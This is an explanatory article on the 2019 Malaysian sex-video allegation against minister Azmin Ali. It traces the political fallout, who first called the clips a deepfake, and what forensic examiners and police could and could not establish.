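# The 2019 video allegedly showing Malaysian minister Azmin Ali, and the claim that it was a deepfake

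## What happened in June 2019, and why did it threaten a minister's career?

In June 2019, Malaysian journalists and politicians received short sex videos of two men from anonymous senders on WhatsApp. The senders presented one of the men as Mohamed Azmin Ali, the country's economic affairs minister. A day later Haziq Abdullah Abdul Aziz, a 27-year-old aide to a deputy minister, said on Facebook that he was one of the men and that Azmin was the other. Azmin denied it, and he and his allies called the videos a plot or a fake. In July the head of the Malaysian police said that the national cybersecurity agency had found the footage authentic but that facial recognition had failed to link Azmin to it, according to Malaysiakini's *Sex video clips of man resembling minister released again* (2019). Prosecutors never charged anyone over the acts shown.

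The case drew attention abroad because some people suspected the video was a deepfake. Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that developed deepfake-detection software, listed it and a case from Gabon as landmarks in the political history of deepfakes, according to Biometric Update's *Harmful application of deepfakes growing rapidly online new report warns*.

A deepfake is a video, image or audio recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to do or say something they did not. The word combines "deep learning", a kind of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks, and "fakes", as Silicon Republic's *96pc of deepfakes online are pornographic in nature* (2019) explains. Some of the scholarly definitions from 2020 collected in *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (2025) include any AI-made video that imitates a real person, while others cover only face swaps made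 to deceive.

In mid-2019 "deepfake" usually meant a face swap. The common method was to train a neural network on many pictures of two people. One part of the network, shared by both faces, learned to reduce each picture to a compact description of pose and expression. Two other parts, one for each person, learned to rebuild a face from that description. To make the swap, the forger ran footage of the first person through the shared part, rebuilt every frame with the second person's face, and laid the result over the original. The bodies, room and movements stayed as filmed, so a sex video faked this way was made from a real sex video.

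Such tools were spreading quickly. Deeptrace's *The State of Deepfakes* (2019) counted 14,678 deepfake videos online, up from 7,964 in December 2018, and attributed the growth partly to tools and services that let non-experts make them. Later in 2019 the Chinese company Momo released Zao, an app that put its users' faces onto characters in film scenes, as *Deepfakes Go Mainstream* notes. About 96% of the videos Deeptrace found were pornography made without the consent of the person shown, and all of those depicted women, according to DW's *'Deepfake' technology sees dramatic rise*. But Deeptrace drew on English-language sources, so its count is a poor guide to what somebody might have commissioned for private circulation in Malaysia.

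### The succession and the sodomy law

In May 2018, the alliance that had governed Malaysia for about sixty years lost the general election to Pakatan Harapan, a coalition led by Mahathir Mohamad. Mahathir was a former prime minister who had joined the opposition to unseat the incumbent, Najib Razak. He won with the help of an old enemy, Anwar Ibrahim, who was in prison when the two agreed to work together. Anwar had been Mahathir's deputy in the 1990s until Mahathir sacked him in 1998. After the victory, Mahathir sought a royal pardon for Anwar and said he would hand over power within two years, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU (2018)). In March 2019, he told Reuters that he would keep the promise but still had not set a date (Ananthalakshmi (2019), *Malaysian cabinet minister denies links to sex video*).

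That delay left room for a rival, Azmin. He was deputy president of Anwar's party, Parti Keadilan Rakyat (People's Justice Party, or PKR), and held a portfolio that many thought more powerful than the finance ministry, according to Lowy Institute's *Mahathir holds all cards again*. Observers considered him close to Mahathir, and analysts had long suspected that he hoped to become prime minister before Anwar did, as SBS News' *A gay sex tape is threatening to end the political careers* reported. With Mahathir in his nineties, anything that took Azmin out of contention could change who governed Malaysia next.

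An accusation of sex between men was especially dangerous because the act is a crime in Malaysia. Section 377B of the Penal Code punishes "carnal intercourse against the order of nature" with up to twenty years in prison and with caning. The provision comes from British colonial law and was still in force in November 2025, according to the legal charity Human Dignity Trust. Convictions are rare, as The Diplomat noted in its coverage of the affair, but Malaysians knew of one very famous example.

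Anwar had gone to prison twice. After his dismissal in 1998, courts sentenced him to six years for corruption in April 1999 and nine years for sodomy in August 2000. The country's top court overturned the sodomy conviction in 2004 and he went free, although the corruption conviction stood, according to BenarNews' *Malaysian King Grants Full Pardon to Jailed Politician Anwar Ibrahim*. In 2008, as he was preparing to return to parliament, prosecutors charged him with sodomy again, this time involving a male former aide. The High Court acquitted him in January 2012, but the Court of Appeal reversed the acquittal in March 2014 and sentenced him to five years. The Federal Court upheld that ruling on 10 February 2015, according to Amnesty International's *Malaysia* (2018). The king pardoned him in May 2018.

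Anwar denied the charges and called them political, and outside observers largely agreed. The IPU's human rights committee, which sent a lawyer to watch the second trial, concluded that the motives for prosecuting him "were not legal in nature". Human Rights Watch said both sets of charges showed "every sign of a political frame-up".

Anwar's cases were an ominous precedent for Azmin. Each had removed a likely prime minister from politics for years, and the second conviction also disqualified Anwar from standing in the 2018 election. But because of those cases, many Malaysians had also come to suspect a conspiracy whenever such an accusation appeared, so an accused politician could offer an explanation that voters already knew.

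### From the first clips to the expulsion

At about 1.25 a.m. on Tuesday 11 June, someone added several reporters to two WhatsApp groups whose names began with the Malay words for an invitation to Hari Raya, the festival at the end of Ramadan. The groups contained three video clips, according to Malaysiakini's *Minister target of sex clip campaign* (2019). Malay Mail (2019) reported two, each about ninety seconds long, along with screenshots of purported bank transactions with Azmin's name on them. The banks said the accounts did not exist. If the banks were right, whoever sent the videos also sent forged documents. That is a good reason to distrust the senders, but it doesn't show how the footage was made.

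When asked about the clips that day, Mahathir said he knew nothing about them. News organisations were cautious, and the first reports did not name the minister. Some Muslim reporters had religious reasons to hold back, because Islamic teaching treats exposing another person's sexual conduct without proof as a grave wrong. One journalist told Columbia Journalism Review that proving such an allegation takes at least four reputable witnesses (*Malaysian sex-tape scandal poses a challenge for Muslim reporters*, 2019).

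At around 2.30 a.m. on 12 June, about twenty-five hours after the first messages, Haziq posted a half-minute video of himself on Facebook, making what he called a sworn confession. He said that he was the man with Azmin in the clips. He also said that someone had filmed them without his permission on 11 May in Azmin's room at the Four Points hotel, during a by-election in Sandakan, a city in the Bornean state of Sabah. He urged the Malaysian Anti-Corruption Commission to investigate Azmin and said that the minister was unfit to lead. Malay Mail (2019) and Malaysiakini's *I was in bed with minister* (2019) both reported the post that morning but withheld the minister's name until he could respond.

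Haziq was senior private secretary to Shamsul Iskandar Mohd Akin, the deputy minister of primary industries. Like Azmin, he belonged to PKR, and he led the party's youth wing in Santubong. Some later accounts wrongly call him an aide to Azmin.

Haziq had publicly confessed to an act that carried up to twenty years in prison, which Columbia Journalism Review called "tantamount to asking for jail time". That risk gave him a strong reason not to invent his own part, which lends some weight to what he said about himself. His post offered no evidence beyond his word for the identity of the other man.

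Azmin issued his denial that afternoon. At 6.58 p.m. two more WhatsApp groups appeared, both named "Azmin Ali Part 2/4", implying that more would follow. They carried two photographs and another video. The people added this time included journalists, the deputy speaker of the lower house of parliament and the police chief of Kuala Lumpur, according to The Malaysian Insight (2019). Malaysiakini's *Azmin denies being in sex video* reported that Anwar defended his deputy and said he had thought the days of sodomy allegations were over.

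On 13 June, Shamsul Iskandar announced that he had suspended Haziq and sent him a show-cause letter, which gave him three days to explain why he should not face discipline (Malaysiakini, *Deputy minister suspends Haziq, slaps him with show cause letter*, 2019). According to Sukumaran, in *Malaysia’s Azmin Ali sex scandal*, Haziq posted a second statement on Facebook the same day, alleging that one of Azmin's staff had asked him to deny that the minister was in the video and had threatened him when he refused.

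Police arrested Haziq at 6 p.m. on Friday 14 June in the international departure hall of Kuala Lumpur's main airport, where he held a ticket to Manila. They did not say why he was going there. They were investigating him for four possible offences, according to Malay Mail (2019). The most serious was under Section 377B. The others were distributing pornographic material (up to three years in prison), intentional insult likely to provoke a breach of the peace (up to two), and improper use of a communications network (up to one). The distribution inquiry fit awkwardly with his claim that he was the victim of a secret recording. Police released him on bail at about 5.45 p.m. the next day. One of his lawyers said that officers had no further questions for the moment and that Haziq was willing to cooperate.

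A few days later he complained that everyone had forgotten his side of the story. "I am a victim as well", he told a newspaper, because somebody had recorded and leaked a private moment. He said he did not know who (Malaysiakini's *Haziq* (2019)). His government contract ended on 18 June, the day the interview appeared. The ministry said the confession video was unethical and broke public service rules (Malay Mail (2019)). That week a YouTube user posted an unverified audio clip (The Sun's *Audio clip said to be third in sex scandal series goes viral*), and in September someone sent six more video clips to a group of more than eighty journalists and several ministers.

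PKR had begun its own disciplinary case on 19 June. Haziq answered the party's letter on 2 July, and the next evening its political bureau voted unanimously to expel him, without ruling on his main accusation. Ahmad Kassim, who chaired the disciplinary board, said Haziq was expelled for accusing a party leader of corruption without evidence, and that the party would wait for the police on "the other matters", according to Free Malaysia Today's *PKR expels Haziq over corruption claims against Azmin* (2019). Anwar told reporters that the board had taken nobody's side (Zaim Ibrahim, *PKR sacks Haziq*, 2019).

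Haziq said he would appeal. In a post quoted in Malaysiakini's *Haziq to appeal PKR sacking* (2019), he argued that he had never called Azmin corrupt and had only asked the commission to look into allegations. The original Malay text, printed in MustShareNews' *Minister Azmin Denies Being In Gay Sex Video*, partly supports him. In it, he urges the commission to investigate Azmin "atas tuduhan korupsi" (on allegations of corruption). But in the next sentence he says Azmin is unfit to lead, and a listener could easily have taken the two together as an accusation.

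Azmin's job was still at risk after Haziq was expelled. There were public calls for him to resign, and Anwar, who had defended him on 12 June, later suggested that he should step down as minister. According to the Lowy Institute, 23 members of PKR's central committee, half of the total, then signed a statement rebuking Anwar for the suggestion. The videos had turned a more or less civil rivalry between the two men into an open split in the party that was due to supply the next prime minister.

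### The activists' objection

Malaysian campaigners for gay and transgender rights objected to the whole contest. Numan Afifi, a community organiser in Kuala Lumpur, told SBS News that the affair had reduced their struggle to "a political chess play by the powerful elites". He also told The Diplomat that Haziq's statement, by moving from a sexual confession to calling the minister unfit for office, encouraged people to think of gay men as morally corrupt. He recalled that organised anti-LGBT groups had formed in direct response to the first case against Anwar, and he feared the same would happen again.

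Thilaga Sulathireh, a co-founder of the transgender rights group Justice for Sisters, said the videos did more immediate harm by making people speculate about the sexuality of others. She said that people exposed this way in Malaysia could face prosecution and pressure to repent at a mosque. The reform government had offered little protection. In its first year, police had raided an LGBT venue and a Sharia court in Terengganu state had ordered the caning of two women.

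These objections apply whether the footage was genuine or forged. Thilaga argued that the criminal law and the stigma around it make extortion and invasions of privacy more common, because they give anyone with a recording power over the people in it. A convincing fake would give its maker much the same power over the people it appeared to show.

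## Who said the video was fake, and did the denial protect the minister?

Denying that you are the person in a video is different from claiming that the video is fake. The denial can be true even if the recording is unaltered, and examiners can test for fabrication without knowing who is on screen. In his own published words, Azmin denied the accusation and alleged a conspiracy, while his lawyer, his political secretary and Mahathir called the videos fake.

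On 12 June, Azmin Ali (2019) replied to Haziq in a statement issued through his ministry. He wrote in Malay that an individual had tried to link him to a pornographic video, and he denied "tuduhan ini" (this accusation) in the strongest terms. The statement does not use "palsu", the Malay word for fake. In the English version, which The Malaysian Insight quoted, he referred to "the allegations of an individual" and wrote, "I categorically deny this vicious libel upon me", so the libel he denied was what Haziq had said about him. Malaysiakini's *It's not me* (2019) reported that he called the affair a "nefarious plot" to destroy his career. The Edge Malaysia's *Azmin* (2019) reported that he also described it as the latest of several attempts to vilify him, including baseless corruption claims and intimidation of his family during Ramadan.

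Azmin's statement did not specify how the plotters had got their video. They could have forged it, used a lookalike or put his name to footage of other people. Some reporters supplied an explanation themselves. Malay Mail reported the next day that Azmin had "rejected the videos as fake", but this was the paper's paraphrase, and his statement contains no such wording.

Mahathir went further on the night of 12 June, when he asked reporters whether they really believed the video and told them not to be stupid. "Nowadays, you can produce all kinds of pictures if you are clever enough," he said, and added that they might one day see such a picture of him, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘I categorically deny this vicious libel’*. His remark could describe ordinary photo editing as well as machine learning, and he offered no evidence that anyone had used either.

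On 13 June Muhammad Hilman Idham, Azmin's political secretary and the deputy head of PKR's youth wing, filed one report about the videos with the police and another with the federal territories' Islamic authorities. The second concerned qazf, the offence of making such an accusation without the witnesses that Islamic law requires. He spoke of "false and evil accusations", Malay Mail reported. The same day, Christina Liew, who led PKR in Sabah, said, "With today's advanced technology, a lot of people can doctor videos like this", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Sabah PKR declares support for Azmin* (2019).

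Hilman said explicitly on 17 June that the videos were fake, after the Australian broadcaster SBS News had quoted forensic experts who found no sign of manipulation. "We are not convinced by these news reports," he said, adding that he had gone to the police because of "our belief that these videos are fake". He raised no technical objection to the experts' work in the remarks reported in Malay Mail's *Azmin’s office refute expert analyses, maintain viral sex videos are fake*. A day later Azmin's lawyer, N. Surendran, wrote of "the notorious fake sex videos" and said the culprits had "sophisticated means", according to Malaysiakini's *Lawyer* (2019). Both men spoke for Azmin, so fabrication was his side's public position, even though he had not put it that way himself.

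### Who introduced the word "deepfake"?

There is no known direct quotation, in English or Malay, of Azmin, Mahathir, Hilman or Surendran using the word "deepfake". Journalists introduced the word, one of them before Azmin had said anything.

At 1.58 p.m. on 12 June, the Malaysian technology site SoyaCincau published an article by Ker (2019), *Is the political aide viral sex video confession real or a deepfake?* Ker reasoned that Haziq's confession needed checking first because only the confession gave the sex clips any credibility. Researchers at the University at Albany had found that deepfakes of the time reproduced blinking poorly, so Ker compared Haziq's blinking with their figures for normal speech. Ker thought the confession looked authentic, but warned that the research was already a year old.

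Others doubted the confession on simpler grounds. Ahmad Nazib Johari, the PKR chief in Haziq's home division of Santubong, said the man in the video was not Haziq, which led Ker to wonder in *Azmin Ali responds to sex scandal allegations* (2019) whether someone had broken into Haziq's Facebook account. Haziq's father said he had studied his son's posture, movement and tone in the confession, "hoping it was fake". He did not think his son was in the sex clips either, according to Free Malaysia Today's *That’s not my son, says Haziq’s father* (2019). Haziq largely settled whether the confession was genuine on 13 June, when he stood by his story in a police report, though this did not prove that he was the man in the sex clips.

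By 15 June, a columnist in The Star was calling "deepfake" the buzzword in Malaysia. Two days later, Free Malaysia Today's *Digital forensics experts not convinced that gay sex videos are fake* (2019) used the word to describe the claims about the clips, but named nobody who had called the clips deepfakes.

In September Deeptrace wrote that Azmin and his supporters, including Mahathir, had argued that the video was "a realistic deepfake". The only article it cited for its account of the scandal was the June SBS News report, which quoted Mahathir's remark about clever people and pictures. The report used the word "deepfake" in describing the view of Kevin Nguyen, a forensic analyst who said he could not rule one out. Deeptrace had turned a general claim of forgery into a specific claim about machine learning and attributed it to Mahathir, who is not on record as making it.

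Azmin's later comments followed the pattern of his first. In January 2020 he spoke of "this fitnah video" ("fitnah" is Malay for slander). When a party colleague revived the allegation in 2025, Azmin again complained of slander. By then convincing fakes were far easier to make and the public knew much more about them, yet the press did not quote him calling the video a fake.

### Two accounts of a meeting

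Hilman and Haziq met in a hotel restaurant in Putrajaya at 2.40 p.m. on 11 June, about twelve hours before Haziq posted his confession. Both later described the conversation to the police, and each accused the other of lying about it.

In his police report, quoted by Malay Mail, Haziq alleged that Hilman had "forced me to deny that it was me" and "asked me to lie for him". He said that when he asked for time to consult his parents, Hilman grew angry and told him that the matter would end within 48 hours with or without his help. On Facebook he addressed Azmin directly: "He asked me to lie for you." According to the police report, Haziq was to deny that he was in the video, but Sukumaran reported a demand that he deny Azmin was in it.

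Hilman answered on 14 June in a statement that Azmin's ministry issued. He said Haziq had called himself the victim of a dirty political game to bring Azmin down, had said the video was fake and had denied being in it. Hilman said he had agreed that Haziq should speak to his family and had advised patience, according to Malaysiakini's *Hilman* (2019). He also filed his own report, accusing Haziq of making a false one.

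If Hilman is right, Haziq was among the first people to call the videos fake, then reversed himself overnight despite the risk of prison. Azmin had offered a possible reason the day before, when he told reporters that he knew Haziq only "from afar", as a party member who had defected and come back, and that this was the character of someone whom others manipulate (Malaysiakini's *Azmin* (2019)). Haziq's version involves no such reversal, but it rests on his word alone. Even proof that Hilman had pressed for a denial would not show who was in the footage, because an aide who sincerely thought the videos were fake would have wanted the same denial. The two men agree that they met and discussed the videos, and that Haziq wanted to talk to his parents.

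### The split in PKR

PKR's leaders at first supported Azmin. The party's political bureau backed him on 12 June, and on 18 June Anwar publicly disagreed with his own political secretary, Farhash Wafa Salvador Rizal Mubarak, who had said that Azmin should quit if proven to be involved (Malay Mail's *Anwar* (2019)). In mid-July police arrested Farhash over the distribution of the videos. He denied any involvement, and they released him after a week, according to Malaysiakini. Azmin's supporters had already been blaming Anwar, and the arrest made the quarrel public.

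On 17 July, reporters asked Anwar whether Azmin should resign. Anwar replied that Azmin needed to resign "if the investigation is conclusive, in terms of the participants of the act", but could choose to stay if investigators had not established who was in the videos. Vethasalam (2019), in *Resign if it’s you in the sex video, Anwar tells Azmin*, reported this condition correctly. Other outlets reported that Anwar wanted Azmin to resign if the clips proved authentic. That condition was much easier to meet, and police announced on 18 July that the clips were authentic.

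Azmin responded that Anwar should "look at the man in the mirror", according to Malaysiakini's *Resign over sex video?* (2019). The joint statement from Azmin's allies called Anwar's remarks divisive and speculative. The political scientist James Chin wrote for the Lowy Institute that the 23 council members who signed it were half of the council, but Bloomberg's *Malaysia Ruling Party Members Lash Out at Anwar Over Sex Video Comments* put the council at 64 members, so the signatories were a little over a third. Five other members of parliament backed them.

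The signatories, Hilman among them, reminded Anwar that PKR had stood by him in 2011, when the police chief declared a sex video implicating him genuine (Free Malaysia Today's *Split widens as Azmin allies in PKR hit out at Anwar* (2019)). As Azmin's allies, they wanted the same loyalty for him, and their argument did not require the new video to be fake.

Anwar backed down within days. On 18 July he denied calling for Azmin's resignation and said reporters had taken him out of context, according to the South China Morning Post's *Anwar Ibrahim says he has numbers to become Malaysian PM*. He then announced that PKR accepted that Azmin "is not involved" in the video. The Jakarta Post's *Anwar Ibrahim accepts IGP's statement Azmin not the person in sex video* (2019) pointed out that this went further than the police statement, which said only that examiners could not identify the two men.

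### After PKR

Azmin declared himself "fully vindicated" on 9 January 2020, Malay Mail reported, after the attorney general announced that he would not prosecute anyone. That claim was overstated, because prosecutors lacked an identification of the people in the video and their decision neither cleared nor implicated him. The decision did remove the immediate legal danger to him, about six weeks before the government fell.

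Malaysians call the government's collapse the Sheraton Move, after the hotel near Kuala Lumpur where politicians gathered on 23 February 2020 to form a new majority. Azmin was one of the organisers. The next day, PKR expelled him and a vice-president, Zuraida Kamaruddin, and nine more of its members of parliament left with them. Mahathir resigned as prime minister, and his party, Bersatu, pulled out of the coalition. On 1 March, Bersatu's president, Muhyiddin Yassin, became prime minister. He made Azmin a senior minister in charge of international trade and industry, a post Azmin kept under the next prime minister until the November 2022 election.

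Malaysiakini described the Sheraton Move as the culmination of the conflict that the scandal had intensified. Most of the departing MPs, including Zuraida and Saifuddin Abdullah, had signed the July statement against Anwar, which partly supports this account. But several signatories stayed in PKR, including Amirudin Shaari, who took Azmin's parliamentary seat from him in 2022. The rivalry over the succession was also older than the videos, so the videos probably hastened the break more than they caused it.

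The allegation resurfaced in Azmin's next party, Bersatu, after he had become its secretary-general. On 29 September 2025, Wan Saiful Wan Jan, a member of the party's supreme council, called him unfit to lead while the video controversy remained unresolved. Wan Saiful said he had once belonged to Azmin's faction but that "new information" had changed his mind (Free Malaysia Today's *Azmin unfit to be Bersatu leader, says Wan Saiful over ‘explicit video’* (2025)). Fulcrum's *Bersatu’s Lack of Discipline Has Given PAS More Control* reports that, at the time, Wan Saiful was denying reports of a scheme to collect sworn declarations against Muhyiddin and accused Azmin of spreading the story.

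The information reportedly suggested that the video was authentic. The police had been saying so since July 2019, but an authentic video does not prove who appears in it. "They live on slander. We rely on facts and knowledge," Azmin replied, as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Azmin hits back at Wan Saiful over fresh claims on 2019 video* (2025).

Several Bersatu state chapters demanded action against Wan Saiful, and by 25 October Focus Malaysia's *Ex-Bersatu leaders slam Muhyiddin as “weak and unprincipled”* (2025) described him as a former Bersatu leader. Saifuddin Abdullah, who had defended Azmin in 2019, now said that Azmin had to resolve the video controversy, according to The Vibes' *Saifuddin calls on Muhyiddin and senior Bersatu leaders to step down* (2025).

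Azmin nevertheless kept his post. In August 2026 he ruled out ever returning to PKR (Berita Harian, *Azmin tegas tidak akan kembali pada PKR, tolak ‘pujukan’ Anwar*, 2026). That November, still secretary-general, he promised a new electoral alliance within a year (Zainudin, *Bersatu to form new electoral alliance within a year, says Azmin*, 2026). Analysts doubted that Bersatu would find partners easily, partly because of the Sheraton Move (Mahpar, *Rekod Bersatu bayangi hasrat terajui kerajaan, kata penganalisis*, 2026).

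### Why the allegation did not end his career

The claim of fabrication probably helped Azmin most in the first five weeks, before the police announced their findings. It gave his supporters an answer to clips that many Malaysians had seen or heard about. Erin Cook, in the Lowy Institute's *Deep fakes could have real consequences Southeast Asia*, called the affair one of the first cases in which the mere suspicion of deepfakes had undermined news reporting. She also compared it to a Rorschach test of how people felt about the accused. If that comparison is right, the claim mainly reassured people who already supported him. If his position had depended on the claim, the police announcement on 18 July that the footage was authentic should have put him in serious trouble, but Anwar was the one who backed down that week.

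Mahathir's support looks more important. He could have dropped Azmin from the cabinet at any time, but instead he called the videos a conspiracy against him. Malaysiakini reported that a leader of the Malaysian Indian Congress, an opposition party, complained that the prime minister's comments would hinder the investigation. On 17 July Mahathir let Azmin decide whether to take leave, saying "you cannot be deemed to be guilty before it is proven in court". In 1998, when a similar allegation was made against Anwar, another senior colleague, Mahathir sacked him before any court had tried him, though the two cases differ in many ways. Chin thought that Mahathir stood to gain most from the turmoil in PKR, because it gave him a reason to delay handing power to Anwar, and reported persistent rumours that Mahathir preferred Azmin as his successor.

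Azmin's faction made it risky for Anwar to press the matter, since a purge could have split the party. But the faction's third of the council could not have protected Azmin from a hostile prime minister. The faction mattered more after February 2020, when Azmin brought ten other MPs to a government with a very thin majority and no longer needed Mahathir.

The failure to identify the men in the footage helped Azmin throughout. Anwar had said Azmin should resign if he was identified, Mahathir wanted proof in court, and prosecutors would not charge anyone without knowing who the men were. Azmin's denial that he was in the video therefore served him better than his allies' claim that it was fabricated, because no official finding ever contradicted his denial. No finding confirmed it either, so Wan Saiful could still use the video against him six years later.

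## What did the forensic examiners and the police establish?

After at least five examinations of the clips between June and December 2019, the two men had still not been identified. The examiners had to judge whether anyone had altered the footage and who was in it. The police also wanted to know who had made and distributed the clips. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

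### The outside analysts in June

Within a week of the leak, SBS News had consulted several specialists about the clips. Kevin Nguyen, who worked for the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, ran checks at six points across the three clips and found no evidence of manipulation. "If it's a deepfake, it's a very good one," he said. If the six points were moments in the footage, his checks could have missed a fault that lasted only a few frames.

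Siwei Lyu, a professor at the University at Albany who works on media forensics, looked for faults typical of face swaps, such as faces turned the wrong way or "floating". He said there was no definite trace of them, "barring the compression artifacts", according to Malaysiakini's *Sex videos do not appear to be altered* (2019). Free Malaysia Today reported that Lyu had concluded the clips could not have been fabricated, which is a much stronger claim than he made.

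Giorgio Patrini, the chief executive of Deeptrace, which later made the case famous, thought the video's resolution was too low for any conclusive analysis. SBS News summarized its analysts as having concluded that the video appeared unaltered, but Patrini had not concluded that.

Denby Weller, who had trained in video verification and worked at the University of Technology Sydney, thought the video looked like it was shot on an upright phone from slightly above the men, and noted that camera height is very hard to fake. According to Free Malaysia Today, she told SBS that this was "a strong hint" against a hidden camera, but not conclusive. Haziq claimed that someone had filmed him without his permission, and the angle is only weak evidence against that claim because a phone hidden on a shelf would also film the bed from above.

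### Why a poor copy can hide a face swap

The face-swap programs of 2019 generated a square image of the face, often no more than 256 pixels across. The forger had to enlarge and rotate it to fit the head, match the skin colour and blend the edges, and each step could leave a trace. The enlarged face could look smoother than the neck, and the blended edge could show as a faint seam. Because the program handled each frame separately, the face might also slide against the head from one frame to the next, which is the "floating" Lyu looked for. And since the forger replaced only the middle of the face, the eyes and nose could point in a slightly different direction from the jaw and ears.

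Compression removes much of this evidence. A common video format such as H.264 divides each frame into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and then rounds off the fine ones, often removing them entirely. Seams and differences in skin texture are mostly fine patterns. Compression also adds blocky edges and smears that an examiner could mistake for a forger's blending. WhatsApp compresses the videos its users send, and each new upload elsewhere can compress them again. A badly misaligned face survives compression better than a seam does, so Lyu's observation is still some evidence.

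Finding no trace of manipulation is stronger evidence that a video is genuine if the test usually detects fakes of that quality. In a hypothetical example, an examiner tests 100 fake and 100 genuine clips, and the test never flags a genuine one. If the test detects 30% of the fakes, the other 70 pass along with the 100 genuine clips, so a clip that passes has a 70 in 170 chance of being fake, or about 41%. If it detects 95% of the fakes, only 5 pass, and the chance drops to 5 in 105, or about 5%.

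The value of a pass also depends on how common fakes are to begin with. If only 20 of the 200 clips were fake, the weaker test would pass 194 clips, 14 of them fake. Passing would lower the chance that a clip was fake only from 10% to about 7%. None of the analysts quoted in June gave a detection rate for footage as poor as this.

Detection has improved since then, mainly for kinds of fake that researchers already have examples of. Researchers usually score a detector by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine video. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In *A Controlled, Internally Audited Negative Result* (2026), a fairly simple detector scored about 0.96 on heavily compressed videos from FaceForensics++, a research collection released in 2019. That is encouraging for old footage,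 because somebody forging a clip in 2019 would probably have used similar methods. But most faces in that collection are well lit and turned towards the camera, which makes them easier to test than grainy figures in a hotel room.

Detectors do much worse on unfamiliar material. *SynthForensics* (2026) tested them on fully AI-generated videos of people, and the best face-based detectors lost 25 to 40 percentage points of AUC on one set after heavy compression. The detectors that compression did not hurt were already close to chance. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) reviewed tests on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024, and reports that open-source detectors lost about half their AUC and no commercial system reached 90% accuracy. *Robust Deepfake Detection, NTIRE 2026 Challenge* (2026), written by the organisers of a competition on the problem, says that researchers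 had studied low-quality images less deeply than new types of fake.

One promising approach is to compare a video with genuine footage of the person it is supposed to show. *MOTIF* (2026) describes a detector of this kind that lost 4.6 points of AUC under heavy compression, while general detectors lost an average of 24.6. Plenty of such footage exists for politicians. But a face that failed the comparison might be forged or might belong to somebody else, so in a case like this one the method could not distinguish a fake from a lookalike.

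### "Negative" and "not achieved"

The police gave the clips to CyberSecurity Malaysia, the national cybersecurity agency, and received its report on Tuesday 16 July, according to The Sun Daily. The Inspector-General of Police, Abdul Hamid Bador, described the findings on television the following night. He said the agency had called the video "tulen" (authentic) but could not be "100 percent certain" who was in it, according to Malaysiakini's *Sex video authentic, identities cannot be confirmed* (2019).

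His written statement on 18 July was worded differently. He wrote that it was "highly probable" that the video was authentic, and that the facial recognition result was "negative" and could not link the person in the video to the "individual mentioned". Malaysiakini's *IGP* (2019) noted that he did not specify whether this cleared Azmin. Chew went further in *Malaysian police appear to clear Azmin Ali in gay sex scandal*, writing that the police had appeared to "effectively clear" the minister.

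Facial recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and measures how similar they are to the numbers for known photographs. A "negative" result means the similarity score was low. If the image is sharp, a low score is evidence that the faces belong to different people, but if it is blurred, the score is almost no evidence because the software may score even the right person low.

Attorney General Tommy Thomas's statement of 9 January 2020 points to the second meaning. He said CyberSecurity Malaysia had concluded that the videos were authentic but that "facial recognition could not be achieved due to poor resolution", as quoted by The Edge Markets. According to the New Straits Times (2020), he said facial recognition had failed for both men in the footage.

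Haziq had publicly said he was one of those men. If that was true, the software failed to recognise a man who was there, so its failure to link Azmin to the footage is no evidence for or against Azmin's presence.

Thomas also left out the word "probable" when he called the videos authentic, though he may only have been simplifying. In the passages the press quoted, neither he nor Hamid said which tests the agency ran or how well those tests worked on poor copies. "Highly probable" is therefore the safer description of the agency's finding.

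Because the agency could not identify the men, the police sent the videos to forensic experts in the United States, who reported in December 2019. They could not make an identification either, which they attributed to the "low resolution and quality of the viral videos" and the small number of frames in which "the suspect" was clearly visible. Their phrase "viral videos" suggests that they worked from circulating copies rather than an original camera file. Reuters' *Malaysia’s attorney-general drops sex-video case; minister denounces plot* reported that Thomas said the reviews had found the footage real, but the only sentence he quoted from the American report is about identification.

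The number of foreign examinations is unclear. Thomas mentioned one American report, but four days later Hamid said that the police had engaged two international firms and that neither could identify the men (Tahir, 2020, *Sex clip file still open, says IGP*).

### The reports Lokman obtained

Lokman Noor Adam sat on the supreme council of Umno, the party that had led the government defeated in 2018. He campaigned for Azmin's prosecution and commissioned his own examinations of the video. The first company he approached, in Jakarta, withdrew and refunded his US$3,000 deposit. He told The Sun Daily he believed someone had made the company a counter-offer.

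On 20 July Lokman announced that Indonesian experts at a second company, which he did not name, had found no editing and had dismissed the idea of a deepfake. He said he had supplied two of the sex videos, about 20 still pictures of Azmin and 12 videos of him from YouTube and Facebook. After enhancing the footage, the experts called one man's face "a match" but did not say that he was Azmin, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Foreign experts confirm gay sex videos, says Umno man*. Lokman said the company's 18-page report was not for the public.

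Enhanced footage is a weak basis for matching a face, because software can sharpen a blurred image but cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded or that compression removed. Malaysiakini's *Cops record Lokman's statement on 'IGP lied about sex video' charge* (2019) reported that Lokman later said the experts had used error level analysis to confirm who the men were. This technique resaves an image at a known compression level and maps how much each area changes, which may reveal edits. It doesn't compare faces, so either Lokman misdescribed the work or the experts used the wrong tool.

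In August he announced a second report, from Verden Forensics, a firm in Birmingham, England. He said it found that both men in the video "matched" photographs of Azmin and Haziq, according to The Malaysian Insight's *Police want Lokman Adam to submit UK forensic firm’s findings* (2019). Malaysiakini's *Lokman hands over sex video analysis report from UK to cops* (2019) reported that the police received the report by 2 September and passed it to CyberSecurity Malaysia.

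Lokman told reporters that Verden had detected no tampering and that Azmin's hairline, sideburn, chin and left brow matched those in the video. But Malay Mail reported that the firm's examiners took copies from a pornography site because attempts to email them the clips had failed. Those copies had probably been compressed at least one more time. Many men share a similar chin or hairline, and Lokman did not estimate how many would have matched equally well.

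Thomas said in January that a private individual had sent the police an unsolicited report, and that it also found that facial recognition could not conclusively identify anyone. Malaysiakini's *Sex videos* (2020) said only that the individual was "believed to be" Lokman. Lokman had obtained at least two reports, so Thomas may have meant either of those or a report from someone else. Hamid said more broadly that the firms used by "the other party" had also failed to identify the men.

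Even if Thomas meant one of Lokman's reports, both descriptions could be accurate, because an examiner can list similar features and still decline to make an identification. Without the full reports, nobody outside the case can check whether Lokman overstated their findings.

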